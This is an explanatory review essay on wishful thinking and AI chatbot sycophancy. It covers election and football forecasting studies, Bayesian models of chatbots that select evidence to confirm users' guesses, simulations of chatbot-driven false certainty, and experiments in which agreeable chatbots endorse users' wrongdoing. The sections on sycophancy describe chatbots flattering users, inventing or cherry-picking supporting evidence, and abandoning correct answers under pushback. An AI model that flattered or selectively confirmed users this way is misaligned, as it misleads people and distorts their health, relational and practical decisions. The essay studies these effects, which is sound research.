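# AI advice and human wishful thinking

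## Wishful thinking, sycophancy and how to measure an advisor's effect

Wishful thinking is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. Psychologists also call it desirability bias and have studied it since the 1930s, mostly through elections, sports and card games. It matters wherever people act on a forecast. A founder who overrates her firm's chances borrows too much, and a patient who overrates the odds that a symptom is harmless sees the doctor late.

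Many people now put such questions to AI chatbots. A chatbot can bring up evidence the person had ignored, which moves their estimate closer to the facts, or it can give the answer they were hoping for. To find out which happens more often, we need a clear definition of the bias and a way to measure an advisor's effect on it.

### What counts as wishful thinking

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) counts an expectation as wishful thinking only if the desire for an outcome caused it. This rules out much of what looks like wishful thinking. People can be too optimistic about a disease simply because nobody told them what raises the risk. A roulette player who thinks his number is due has misunderstood chance, and would make the same mistake with no money at stake.

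A correlation between hopes and forecasts is not enough either. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishing could produce that pattern. So could voters who drift toward the likely winner, or who know things about a candidate that shape both their vote and their forecast. Krizan and Windschitl also set aside outcomes that people can influence, since a runner who badly wants to win trains harder and really does have a better chance. (Plenty of the hopes people bring to an advisor, about an exam or a business, are partly of this kind.)

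Motivated reasoning is searching for or weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. Wishful thinking is motivated reasoning about an outcome. Krizan and Windschitl thought the evidence for motivated reasoning in general was compelling, but doubted that it carries over automatically to forecasts, because events show whether a forecast was right. A student who dismisses a test she failed as a bad test may never learn that the test was fair, whereas a fan who predicts a win will learn the result after the game. Fear of being wrong or badly disappointed may therefore restrain the fan's wishful thinking.

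Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, whether or not one wants them to be true. A pessimistic investor who notices only bad news shows this bias even though he hopes for good news.

Krizan and Windschitl kept only the experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome, and they called the evidence "surprisingly thin". Most of it came from one card game, in which participants draw from a deck with a known share of marked cards. Drawing a marked card sometimes wins money or points and sometimes loses them. Across 12 samples, the odds that participants predicted an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when it was the desirable one. They showed no bias across nine samples when asked for a probability instead of a prediction. In a few more lifelike contests, such as dart throwing, desirability had a small effect on stated probabilities.

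One likely reason is that anyone who knows half the cards carry a mark can answer "50%", while predicting the next card requires a guess, which a wish can influence. Later experiments fit this explanation. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues gave students a reason to want one toy car to win a race, then had them predict the winner. The students' predictions were biased toward the car they wanted to win, most strongly when the two cars looked equally fast. *People express more bias in their predictions than in their likelihood judgments* (2023) confirms that the form of the question matters. Two researchers could test the same chatbot on the same users and disagree about wishful thinking because one asked "who will win?" and the other asked "how likely is it?"

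### A season of football forecasts

A small cash prize may create too weak a desire to reveal much wishful thinking. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) therefore studied fans of teams in the National Football League, the top American football league, because they already cared who won. Each week of the 17-week 2008 season, the fans predicted the winner and winning margin of every game in the coming round. The analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 weekly surveys.

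The conditions favoured learning. Participants could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and the week's best forecaster won $50. They saw the game results, and the researchers posted everyone's earnings on a website.

Favourite teams won exactly half their games. Their fans picked them to win 69% of the time. The bias dipped a little early in the season and then rose again, and after four months it was as strong as it had been after four weeks. Fans did seem to learn something: their picks tracked actual results more closely as the season went on, but only in games involving their own team, which they presumably watched most. (The learning is less secure than the bias. When Massey and colleagues looked at predicted margins instead of winners, accuracy did not improve.)

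The fans chose their own teams, so the evidence that desire caused their optimism depends on statistical controls. Without controls, fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after Massey and colleagues controlled for the bookmakers' expected margin, team quality and the fan's familiarity with the team. Half the participants also rated each week how badly they wanted their team to win, and stronger desire was associated with more optimistic picks. But they gave that rating after predicting, so some may have wanted a win more because they had just predicted one.

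The bias was largest in close games. When the bookmakers' line implied an even chance, fans picked their team about 70% of the time. The 70% is a share of picks, not the probability fans gave their team of winning, and a fan who thinks that probability is 52% will pick his team every time. But the bias also appeared in the predicted margins, so fans were doing more than breaking ties in their team's favor.

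Fans might also pick their team out of loyalty, without believing it will win. Simmons and Massey (2012) tested this in *Is Optimism Real?* by offering 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Among those whose favourite team was playing, 81% picked it for $5 and 76% picked it for $50, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 55% of them supported the stronger side. The bias also appeared among the 313 participants whose follow-up answers suggested complete sincerity, because they said they were extremely motivated to be accurate and would be surprised to be wrong. A few fans were probably just being loyal, but most seem to have believed their predictions.

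### Attempts to remove the bias

Experience and money did little to reduce wishful thinking among football fans. Information has a mixed record too. In *Attempts to Debias Wishful Thinking in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Norris studied 299 participants on the day before the election. He gave some accurate polling figures, others the predictions of five political experts, and the rest nothing. Among those given polls, 80% predicted a win for their preferred candidate, compared with 77% of those given expert predictions and 76% of those given neither.

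This is close to an experiment on advice, and the advice did not help. But both the polls and the expert panel favored Hillary Clinton, so they could only have corrected Donald Trump's supporters, and there were 113 of those across three groups. A modest effect could easily have gone undetected in a sample that small.

Perspective-taking looked more promising at first. Rose and Aspiras (2020), in *To hope was to expect*, asked people to imagine the election from the point of view of someone who preferred the other candidate, and the link between preference and forecast weakened. Smith, Windschitl and Crawley (2026), in *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, tried the same exercise the day before the vote, this time with a $1 bonus for a correct prediction, but the exercise made no difference.

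The clearest partial success comes from Argentina. In the week before the first round of the 2023 presidential election, Marino Fages (2024), in *Motivated Forecasts*, asked 1,162 students and alumni of a public university to forecast inflation, unemployment and two exchange rates under each of the three main candidates. Half could earn extra entries in a prize draw if those forecasts were accurate, while the other half could earn them for accurate forecasts on unrelated topics, such as football results. Separately, half of all participants learned the correct current figures before forecasting.

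The incentive narrowed the gap between people's most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios. For the black-market dollar, the price Argentines watch most closely, the gap fell by 170 pesos, or 28%. It also shrank for inflation and unemployment, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The economic figures made forecasts of the official exchange rate less scattered but did not reliably narrow the gaps between candidates. The exception was unemployment, the figure participants knew least about. There, the information cut the gap by about five percentage points among participants not paid for economic accuracy. A revised version, *Partisan Bias in Economic Forecasts* (Marino-Fages, 2026), describes information as having some effect on the gaps, but a weaker one than incentives.

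Nobody has run the comparison that would show why money narrowed the gap in exchange rate forecasts but didn't work on football fans. One possibility is that people carelessly give a hostile number when forecasting the exchange rate under a president they dislike, and a small reward is enough to make them more careful. Marino Fages found that the change came mainly from more favorable forecasts for the opposing candidates. Most of the gap remained, and some of it may have reflected sincere economic beliefs, since a voter can back a candidate because she expects his policies to bring prices down.

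### Sycophancy

The advisors in these experiments were polls, experts and official statistics, which did not adjust to the person reading them, whereas a chatbot can. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports.

A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone designing it to be. Developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. If people on average give better ratings to answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct. A user who badly wants a particular answer is also a poor judge of whether it deserves a high rating.

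The degree of sycophancy varies between models and with the instructions a model receives. Experimenters therefore often compare a chatbot told to be more or less agreeable with a default chatbot, one given no such instructions.

Sycophancy in a chatbot's answers does not necessarily increase wishful thinking in the user's beliefs. The user may see through the flattery, or may already have been so certain that agreement adds nothing. We therefore cannot tell how flattery affects users' forecasts just by measuring how often a model flatters them.

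### The preference gap

The preference gap is a simple way to measure users' wishful thinking. It is the average probability given by people who want an outcome, minus the average given by people who do not. For example, in an invented town about to vote on a new tram line, supporters put the chance that the measure passes at 68% on average and opponents put it at 47%, a gap of 21 percentage points. After both groups consult a chatbot, the supporters' average is 60% and the opponents' is 52%, so the gap has fallen to 8 points.

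The usual way to test whether the chatbot made everyone more accurate is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two groups are the same size and that everyone gives their group's average probability.

| | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
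| Supporters' probability | 68% | 60% |
| Opponents' probability | 47% | 52% |
| Preference gap | 21 points | 8 points |
| Average Brier score if the measure passes | 0.192 | 0.195 |
| Average Brier score if it fails | 0.342 | 0.315 |

If the tram wins, the advice will have removed most of the gap but made the town's forecasts very slightly worse. The supporters had been closer to the truth, whatever their reasons, and the chatbot lowered their estimates. One vote is little evidence of forecasting skill. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a person calls 70% likely should come true.

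An advisor can also improve the score without narrowing the gap. Raising both groups' estimates by ten points, to 78% and 57%, leaves the gap at 21 and improves the score considerably if the measure passes. In a real case, the football fans' picks came to track results better while their bias stayed the same. Persuading the whole town that the tram is 95% certain eliminates the gap but produces a very poor score if the measure fails. Neither the gap nor the Brier score changes if a supporter says 68% before and after the conversation but becomes much surer that 68% is right.

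Another weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that people change their answers when asked twice. Researchers can correct for this with a no-advice control group, which answers twice without consulting anyone. If the gap in that group also fell, say from 21 points to 15, then the chatbot accounts for only 7 of the 13 points in the example.

### Leanings, beliefs and desires

Even a well-measured gap does not prove wishful thinking, because people who want different things often believe different things for other reasons. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert reported that, under Republican presidents, Republican-affiliated forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic-affiliated forecasters did. They trace this difference, which resembles wishful thinking, to different beliefs about how tax cuts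 affect the economy.

Separating the effect of hopes from the effect of beliefs requires people who expect an outcome they don't want. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, found such people before the 2016 US election, when many Trump supporters expected Clinton to win. They deliberately recruited about equal numbers of people who expected their candidate to win and people who expected their candidate to lose, and showed each person polling evidence that favoured one candidate or the other. The final analysis included 811 people.

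People shifted their beliefs further toward the evidence when it favoured the candidate they wanted, whichever candidate they had expected to win. They showed little confirmation bias. If anything, they shifted more toward evidence that contradicted their expectation, mainly because those who were already nearly certain had no room to become surer. Tappin and colleagues suggest that conflicting desires may have caused some of the polarisation that earlier researchers attributed to prior beliefs.

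Most experiments on AI advice do not make this separation. They record what a person believes before taking advice, or their leaning, which is the direction they say they favour at that point. Researchers can use leanings to measure whether advice brings people with opposite leanings closer together (convergence) or drives them further apart (divergence). This is useful to know, but it differs from the preference gap, because people can lean toward an option they don't want. For example, a manager may lean toward closing a branch she would love to keep open.

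The effect of agreeing with someone depends on whether they want their belief to be true. If a man is convinced that a lump in his neck is cancer but desperately wants to be wrong, a chatbot that agrees with him strengthens a belief he hopes is false. An experimenter who had recorded only his belief would wrongly count this as the chatbot giving him the answer he wanted.

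## The case for amplification: evidence chosen to agree with the user

An agreeable chatbot can mislead someone without flattering them or stating anything false. Suppose a man thinks a diet works and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with four true stories of people who lost weight. Each story is some evidence for the diet. But if the chatbot chose the stories to match his belief, he would have heard four like them even if the diet failed most people who tried it, so he has no good reason to be surer than before.

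Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modeled this worry mathematically and then tested it on people. In their argument, the user weighs every piece of evidence correctly and makes only one mistake, which is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample of the world. The argument does not assume that he is gullible or vain, or that he hopes for a particular answer. It therefore concerns beliefs, and applies to wishes only when people state a hope as a belief, like a patient who types "it's probably nothing, right?"

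### Why careful reasoning does not help

Bayes's rule is the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who follows the rule and gets a fair sample of evidence will eventually settle on the explanation that best predicts what she sees, out of those she is considering. If the true explanation is among them, she will come to believe it.

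An invented example shows what goes wrong when the sample is not fair. A city has redesigned its bus routes. If the change shortened most journeys, 80% of passengers' reports are favourable, and if it did not, 20% are. A hundred residents each put the chance that the change worked at 60%. When they talk to a chatbot, 60 say the change worked and 40 say it didn't. The chatbot chooses each resident's report as if what that resident said were true, so those who said the change worked get a favourable report 80% of the time, and the others get one 20% of the time.

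In total, 56 residents get a favourable report and 44 an unfavourable one. Under Bayes's rule, the first group goes from 60% to 86% and the second falls to 27%. The average across all 100 residents is still 60%.

As more reports come in, about 60 residents become nearly certain that the change worked and about 40 become nearly certain that it didn't, so the average forecast is again 60%. This happens whether or not the buses got faster, and the forecasts get worse in either case. The average Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.40 if the change worked, and from 0.36 to 0.60 if it failed.

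Batista and Griffiths prove the same thing for any set of hypotheses. A user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to the probability she gives it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot draws a new example, d₁, from the examples that h* would produce. She then applies Bayes's rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ p(d₁ | d₀)

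The last term is the probability she gave this example before she saw it. It is the average of the example's probability under each hypothesis, weighted by her belief in that hypothesis.

To find her average new belief, we multiply the right-hand side by the chance that the chatbot actually produces d₁, and add up over all possible examples. She drew h* from her own beliefs and the chatbot drew the example from h*, so that chance is also p(d₁ | d₀), and it cancels the denominator. This leaves p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀), added up over every possible example. Under any single hypothesis, the chances of all the examples sum to 1, so the total is p(h | d₀), the belief she started with.

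She also has little chance of noticing the problem, because the cancellation makes each kind of example turn up exactly as often as she expected.

An individual user who sticks with h* keeps receiving examples typical of h*, so she grows more confident in it, just as she would grow more confident in the truth if the examples came from the world. She chose h* based only on d₀, which is still her only real evidence.

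Honest evidence should also leave average confidence unchanged, so an unchanged average is not suspicious in itself. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gives a short proof that, before seeing any evidence, a person who reasons correctly must expect to end up, on average, exactly as confident as she is now. If she expected to become surer, she should be surer already. But honest evidence tends to push her toward the truth, while the sycophantic chatbot's examples push her toward whatever she said.

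This result depends on people voicing each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If the hundred residents instead told the chatbot the answer they thought likelier, 80 of them would get a favourable report, and their average belief would climb from 60% to 74% after one round. An unchanged average is therefore the mild case. When most people already lean the same way and report their best guess, the same chatbot moves the group's average further in that direction.

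### A number puzzle with a chatbot

To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and he said whether each one fitted the rule. People tended to guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and then try 8-10-12, which fits that guess. Wason said yes, but the rule was only that the numbers increase.

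Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Failing to Falsify* that six of the 29 participants named the right rule at their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Those six had tried 1.79 sets that contradicted their guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

Trying examples that fit one's guess can expose a wrong guess if the true rule is narrower, since some of those examples will get a "no". The habit fails when the guess is narrower than the rule, because every fitting example then gets a "yes" and the guess looks better each time.

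In the new version, the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied the examples. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Each of 557 people recruited online saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot then showed them another set of three numbers, and they guessed and rated again, for a total of three rounds. The typical participant took about five minutes.

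Batista and Griffiths randomly varied how the chatbot picked its examples. For someone who had guessed "increases by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm that guess might show 8-10-12, and one instructed to disconfirm it might show 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the true rule. Another group saw examples from a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of what they had guessed. The default chatbot ran the game with no instructions on how to choose examples.

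| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants who saw random examples found the right answer five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Their confidence also fell sharply, since one random set of even numbers usually rules out a guess like "increases by two." For most of them this drop was appropriate, because 70% still hadn't found the rule at the end. With the default chatbot, 94% hadn't found it, but the group as a whole had become slightly more confident.

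The results for confidence support the theory better than the results for discovery. The 30-point gap in confidence between the confirming and disconfirming groups is far too large to be chance. Their 5.7-point gap in discovery could easily be chance, although Batista and Griffiths had predicted a real difference before collecting the data. The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one by 8.2 points, but the difference was only just significant, on a one-sided test. With about a hundred people in each group, 5.9% is six people. The comparison with random examples is statistically much more secure, though Batista and Griffiths had not registered that prediction in advance.

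Contradicting people probably had a limited benefit because an example chosen to disprove one guess may disprove only that guess. Someone who sees 2-8-14 can give up "increases by two" and move to "increases by equal steps", which is also wrong. A random set such as 40-6-18 rules out both. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, opposing the user's guess is a poor substitute for ignoring it, because the guess still determines which evidence appears, as it does when evidence is chosen to agree with the user.

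Dropout complicates the comparison with random examples. Among people who saw random examples, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming examples. Perhaps the random examples frustrated people, and the ones who stayed were better at puzzles. But dropout cannot explain the whole difference. Even if 16% also left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

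A harder problem is that everyone in the experiment used a chatbot. Without a no-advice control, the 5.9% doesn't tell us whether the default chatbot left people worse off than they would have been alone. Wason's participants are no substitute, since they had a different rule, chose their own tests and could take up to 45 minutes. The random list also sets a very high standard. It came from someone who knew the answer and drew examples from it without bias, and people with a question about their health or their business have no such source. Their alternatives are a search engine, a friend or their own memory, all of which select evidence too. (Batista and Griffiths note that people often type their hunch into a search engine, as in "caffeine health risks", and get results to match.)

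The experiment measured how selected examples affect a belief that people had formed seconds earlier, and nobody wanted a particular rule to be true. The effect might be stronger when people hope that a belief is true, since the voters whom Tappin and colleagues studied responded more to polls they liked. But it might also be weaker for a diagnosis, because people have more reason to be careful about a diagnosis than about a number puzzle.

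### Does the default chatbot flatter, or just test badly?

Batista and Griffiths call the default chatbot's behaviour sycophantic because its effects closely matched those of the chatbot instructed to confirm. This similarity does not show what caused the behaviour, and the researchers list several possibilities. Training on user ratings may have rewarded agreement, or the chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request to check it. It may also have continued the conversation in the way that best fitted what came before.

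Jhaveri and colleagues provide evidence for an explanation that doesn't depend on flattery. They had eleven language models play the number game without a user, proposing sets of three numbers and receiving a yes or no. All eleven proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that contradicted it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, proposed about four fitting sets for every contradicting one. GPT-5.1 was not among the eleven, but a model with the same habit would give users confirming examples even if it had no tendency to flatter them.

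Results from the fifth group in Batista and Griffiths's experiment support the same conclusion. Its chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but none about which numbers to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, twice the share with the default chatbot. The counts are too small to conclude that praise helps, but they don't suggest that a warmer tone alone hides the truth any more than the default chatbot does.

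The user gets the same result whatever the cause, but the cause matters to a developer because the remedies differ. Jhaveri and colleagues found that prompts borrowed from psychology, such as an instruction to try an example opposite to the last one, raised the models' average success from 42% to 56%. Such prompts might help with a bad testing habit, but they would not obviously help with a chatbot that has learned that users prefer agreement.

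### A hundred rounds of agreement

Three rounds of a puzzle moved people's confidence by a few points, but some of the most worrying reports about chatbots involve weeks of conversation. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was "trapped in a false universe". If sycophancy contributed, it strengthened a belief he is unlikely to have wanted to be true.

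Kartik Chandra and colleagues at MIT and the University of Washington built a simulation to see whether sycophancy alone could produce such spirals in someone who reasons perfectly. As the advertising trade site PPC Land describes it, the question has two possible answers, for example whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and the user begins at 50%. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately receives two facts, each of which points to the true answer 60% of the time and to the false one 40%. It reports one item to her, and she updates by Bayes's rule.

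An item that points to the false answer is therefore 1.5 times as likely if that answer is correct as if it is wrong, so it multiplies her odds on the false answer by 1.5. One such item raises her confidence in that answer from 50% to 60%, and five raise it to 88%. If she sees twelve more items for the false answer than for the true one, her odds reach about 130 to 1, just over 99%. Chandra and colleagues use 99% as their threshold for a catastrophic spiral because a person that sure might act on the belief and cancel a vaccination.

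This user trusts the chatbot completely, assuming that it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. When the chatbot really does this, she almost never reaches false certainty. It can still happen by bad luck, but the chance that facts supporting the false view ever outnumber those supporting the true one by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever evidence will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied how often this happened, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. Even when the chatbot flattered in only one round in ten, false certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The rate rose with sycophancy, reaching 50% when the chatbot flattered in every round.

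The 50% follows from the same logic as the bus example. A chatbot that always invents agreement gives the user no information about the world, so the opinions she happens to voice early on determine which answer she comes to believe. Each simulated user starts at 50%, and half end up certain of the wrong answer.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made false claims just as often but at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It too produced false certainty, though significantly less often. False claims do more damage when they agree with the user, because each one makes her more likely to repeat her opinion, which prompts another false claim in its favor.

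The simulation does not show how often real chatbots pick evidence to suit the user. Chandra and colleagues suggest that today's models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, based on 2025 measurements by Fanous and colleagues. But those measurements recorded whether models changed their answers to medical and mathematical questions when users pushed back, not how they chose evidence. According to Batista and Griffiths, the overall rate was 58.2%, and models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases.

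### A chatbot that tells only the truth

Developers can try to stop a chatbot from inventing things, for instance by making it look up and cite sources. Chandra and colleagues modelled such a chatbot as one that must report one of its two facts but can still choose which.

Choosing between two facts makes a large difference. Suppose the user has just voiced the false belief. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can report one unless both facts point to the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so it supports the false belief 64% of the time. The conversation moves the user further from the truth even though she hears a true fact every round and most facts point the other way.

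The same chatbot helps her when she voices the true belief. It then reports a misleading fact only if both of its facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. The overall effect depends on which opinion she voices more often. On average, the facts she hears point to the truth until her confidence in the false answer reaches about 71%, and away from it above that. If she starts undecided, three early misleading facts are enough to push her past 71%. This is why many of the simulated users learned the truth quickly while others became certain of the opposite.

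Restricting the chatbot to facts greatly reduces false certainty but does not eliminate it. Charts reproduced by The Decoder show false certainty rising much more gradually with a factual chatbot than with one that can make things up. The probabilities above imply a rate of roughly 15% when the factual chatbot flatters in every round, compared with 50% without the restriction. Even when it flatters in only one round in ten, the rate stays significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

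How much a rule against false statements protects the user also depends on how many facts the chatbot can choose from. In the simulation it has only two. With five, it could find one that supports the false belief 92% of the time, and with ten, more than 99% of the time. A real chatbot can draw on thousands of studies, anecdotes and expert opinions about any popular question, so the rule may restrain it far less than in the simulation when the subject is contested. There may be few respectable facts on the wrong side of a settled question.

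The problem is older than chatbots. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A buyer who takes every point at face value will pay too much. In the comments, Yudkowsky adds that a buyer who knows the arguer is selecting evidence should grow more confident with each point, then much less confident when the arguer stops, because stopping shows that the arguer has no more points to make.

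The high rates of false certainty depend on Chandra's simulated user trusting the chatbot and never making this allowance. When the user suspects sycophancy, the rates are far lower, though at many settings they are still higher than with an impartial chatbot.

Other assumptions also matter. For a hundred rounds, the simulated user hears about the question only from the chatbot, with no doctor, newspaper or friend to contradict it. She treats each item as new and independent, where a real user might notice the same argument being repeated. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers rather than measuring them. They report that a user who initially leans toward the truth reaches false certainty less often, although the pattern across chatbots stays the same.

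The paper presents the perfect reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, so if she fails, the rest of us should expect to do worse. That doesn't quite follow, because her weakness is that she responds fully to evidence from a source she has misjudged. A stubborn person would be safer. Someone who gave each item half its proper weight would need 23 net items to pass 99%, while the perfect reasoner needs 12, but would also learn more slowly from an honest advisor.

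## The case for amplification: people who became surer they were right

People guessing a number rule don't much care which rule is correct, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister usually want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

Belief in one's own innocence is a strong case of wanting an answer. Most people value thinking of themselves as decent, and someone who was at fault owes an apology. Events rarely correct the belief, either, since no final score shows who was wrong in a family argument. (Strictly, this is motivated reasoning and not wishful thinking, because nobody is predicting an outcome.)

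People can also believe one thing about a quarrel and want to believe another. A user who writes "I think I did something wrong" believes she is at fault and probably hopes she isn't. A chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you" contradicts her belief by telling her what she probably hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* to explain social sycophancy, their term for affirming a user's actions and self-image, whether or not the chatbot agrees with any particular claim. They measured how often chatbots do this, then tested how it affects people.

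### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues collected 3,027 personal advice questions that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and put them to 11 models. GPT-4o labelled each answer according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly rejected it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsements divided by the number of endorsements and rejections combined. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the tests ran from March to August 2025, so the figures describe an older generation of chatbots.

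The "49% more often than humans" in the paper's abstract is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying rates for the advice questions as 39% for humans and between 77% and 94% for the models. The models' average is about 87%, 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* told readers that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm them, which understates the finding because it would put the models at about 58%.

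However, these rates exclude answers that took no clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of answers, depending on the model, and about two thirds of human answers. Explicit endorsements made up about 12% of all human answers and between 11% and 40% of each model's answers. Most of the models still endorsed users more often than people did, but most answers from every model contained no explicit endorsement.

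A second test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models cleared the poster 51% of the time. For example, one poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human rate is zero only because of how the posts were selected, which also means that any mistake by a model counts as taking the user's side. Random guessing between the two verdicts would also have cleared about half the posters.

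The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Again counting only answers with a clear position, models endorsed 47% of them on average, but individual models ranged from 22% to 71%.

### Three experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to see how this affects people. Two used imagined conflicts based on four posts in which Reddit users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. In one, a man tells his family that his wife is pregnant at the home of his sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants imagined themselves in his position, then some read a reply saying he was not in the wrong and the others read one saying he was.

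In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of live chat. To take part, they had to have experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. The agreeable chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The critical chatbot had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while staying polite.

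Afterwards, participants rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Cheng and colleagues averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to make amends. The table shows the estimated difference between people who got agreement and people who got criticism, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

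| Type of conflict | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined; the reply's tone also varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined; the reply's stated author also varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

None of these differences is plausibly due to chance. In the live chat, participants rated their own behaviour about 5.2 on average after agreement and 4.2 after criticism, where 4 is the midpoint. The effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply changed either rating.

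Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the messages.

Feeling more in the right isn't always a mistake. In the imagined conflicts, people who felt more in the right moved further from the Reddit community's verdict. The real conflicts had no verdict, and Cheng and colleagues chose situations in which either side could have a reasonable case. Some participants may have blamed themselves too much at first and come away with a fairer view. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot's stance influences how people judge themselves, but not that the agreeable chatbot made their judgments less accurate.

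The agreeable chatbot may have had this effect partly because it rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. Fewer than 10% of its messages did, a far smaller share than the critical chatbot's. This omission resembles the selected examples in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. But the experiment did not vary the omission separately from the chatbot's verdict, so we can't tell how much it mattered.

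### Agreement compared with criticism, neutrality and no advice

The main objection to these results is that they compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one. Every participant received advice, and participants rated their behaviour only after the conversation. If people who had talked to no one would have averaged 4.2 in the live study, then the agreeable chatbot made participants surer by a full point. But if they would have averaged 5.2, the agreeable chatbot had no effect and the critical one made participants less sure.

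Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. They also checked how default chatbots would have behaved, by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live study and collecting their next replies. Both endorsed users at rates much closer to the agreeable chatbot's than to the critical one's. (They were continuing conversations that the experimental chatbots had begun, which may have influenced them.)

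This makes the comparison more relevant to ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot of that generation about a quarrel will probably end up surer that she was right than if she had asked a blunt critic. But many people would otherwise ask a friend who has also heard only one side, or ask nobody at all, and the experiments don't cover either case.

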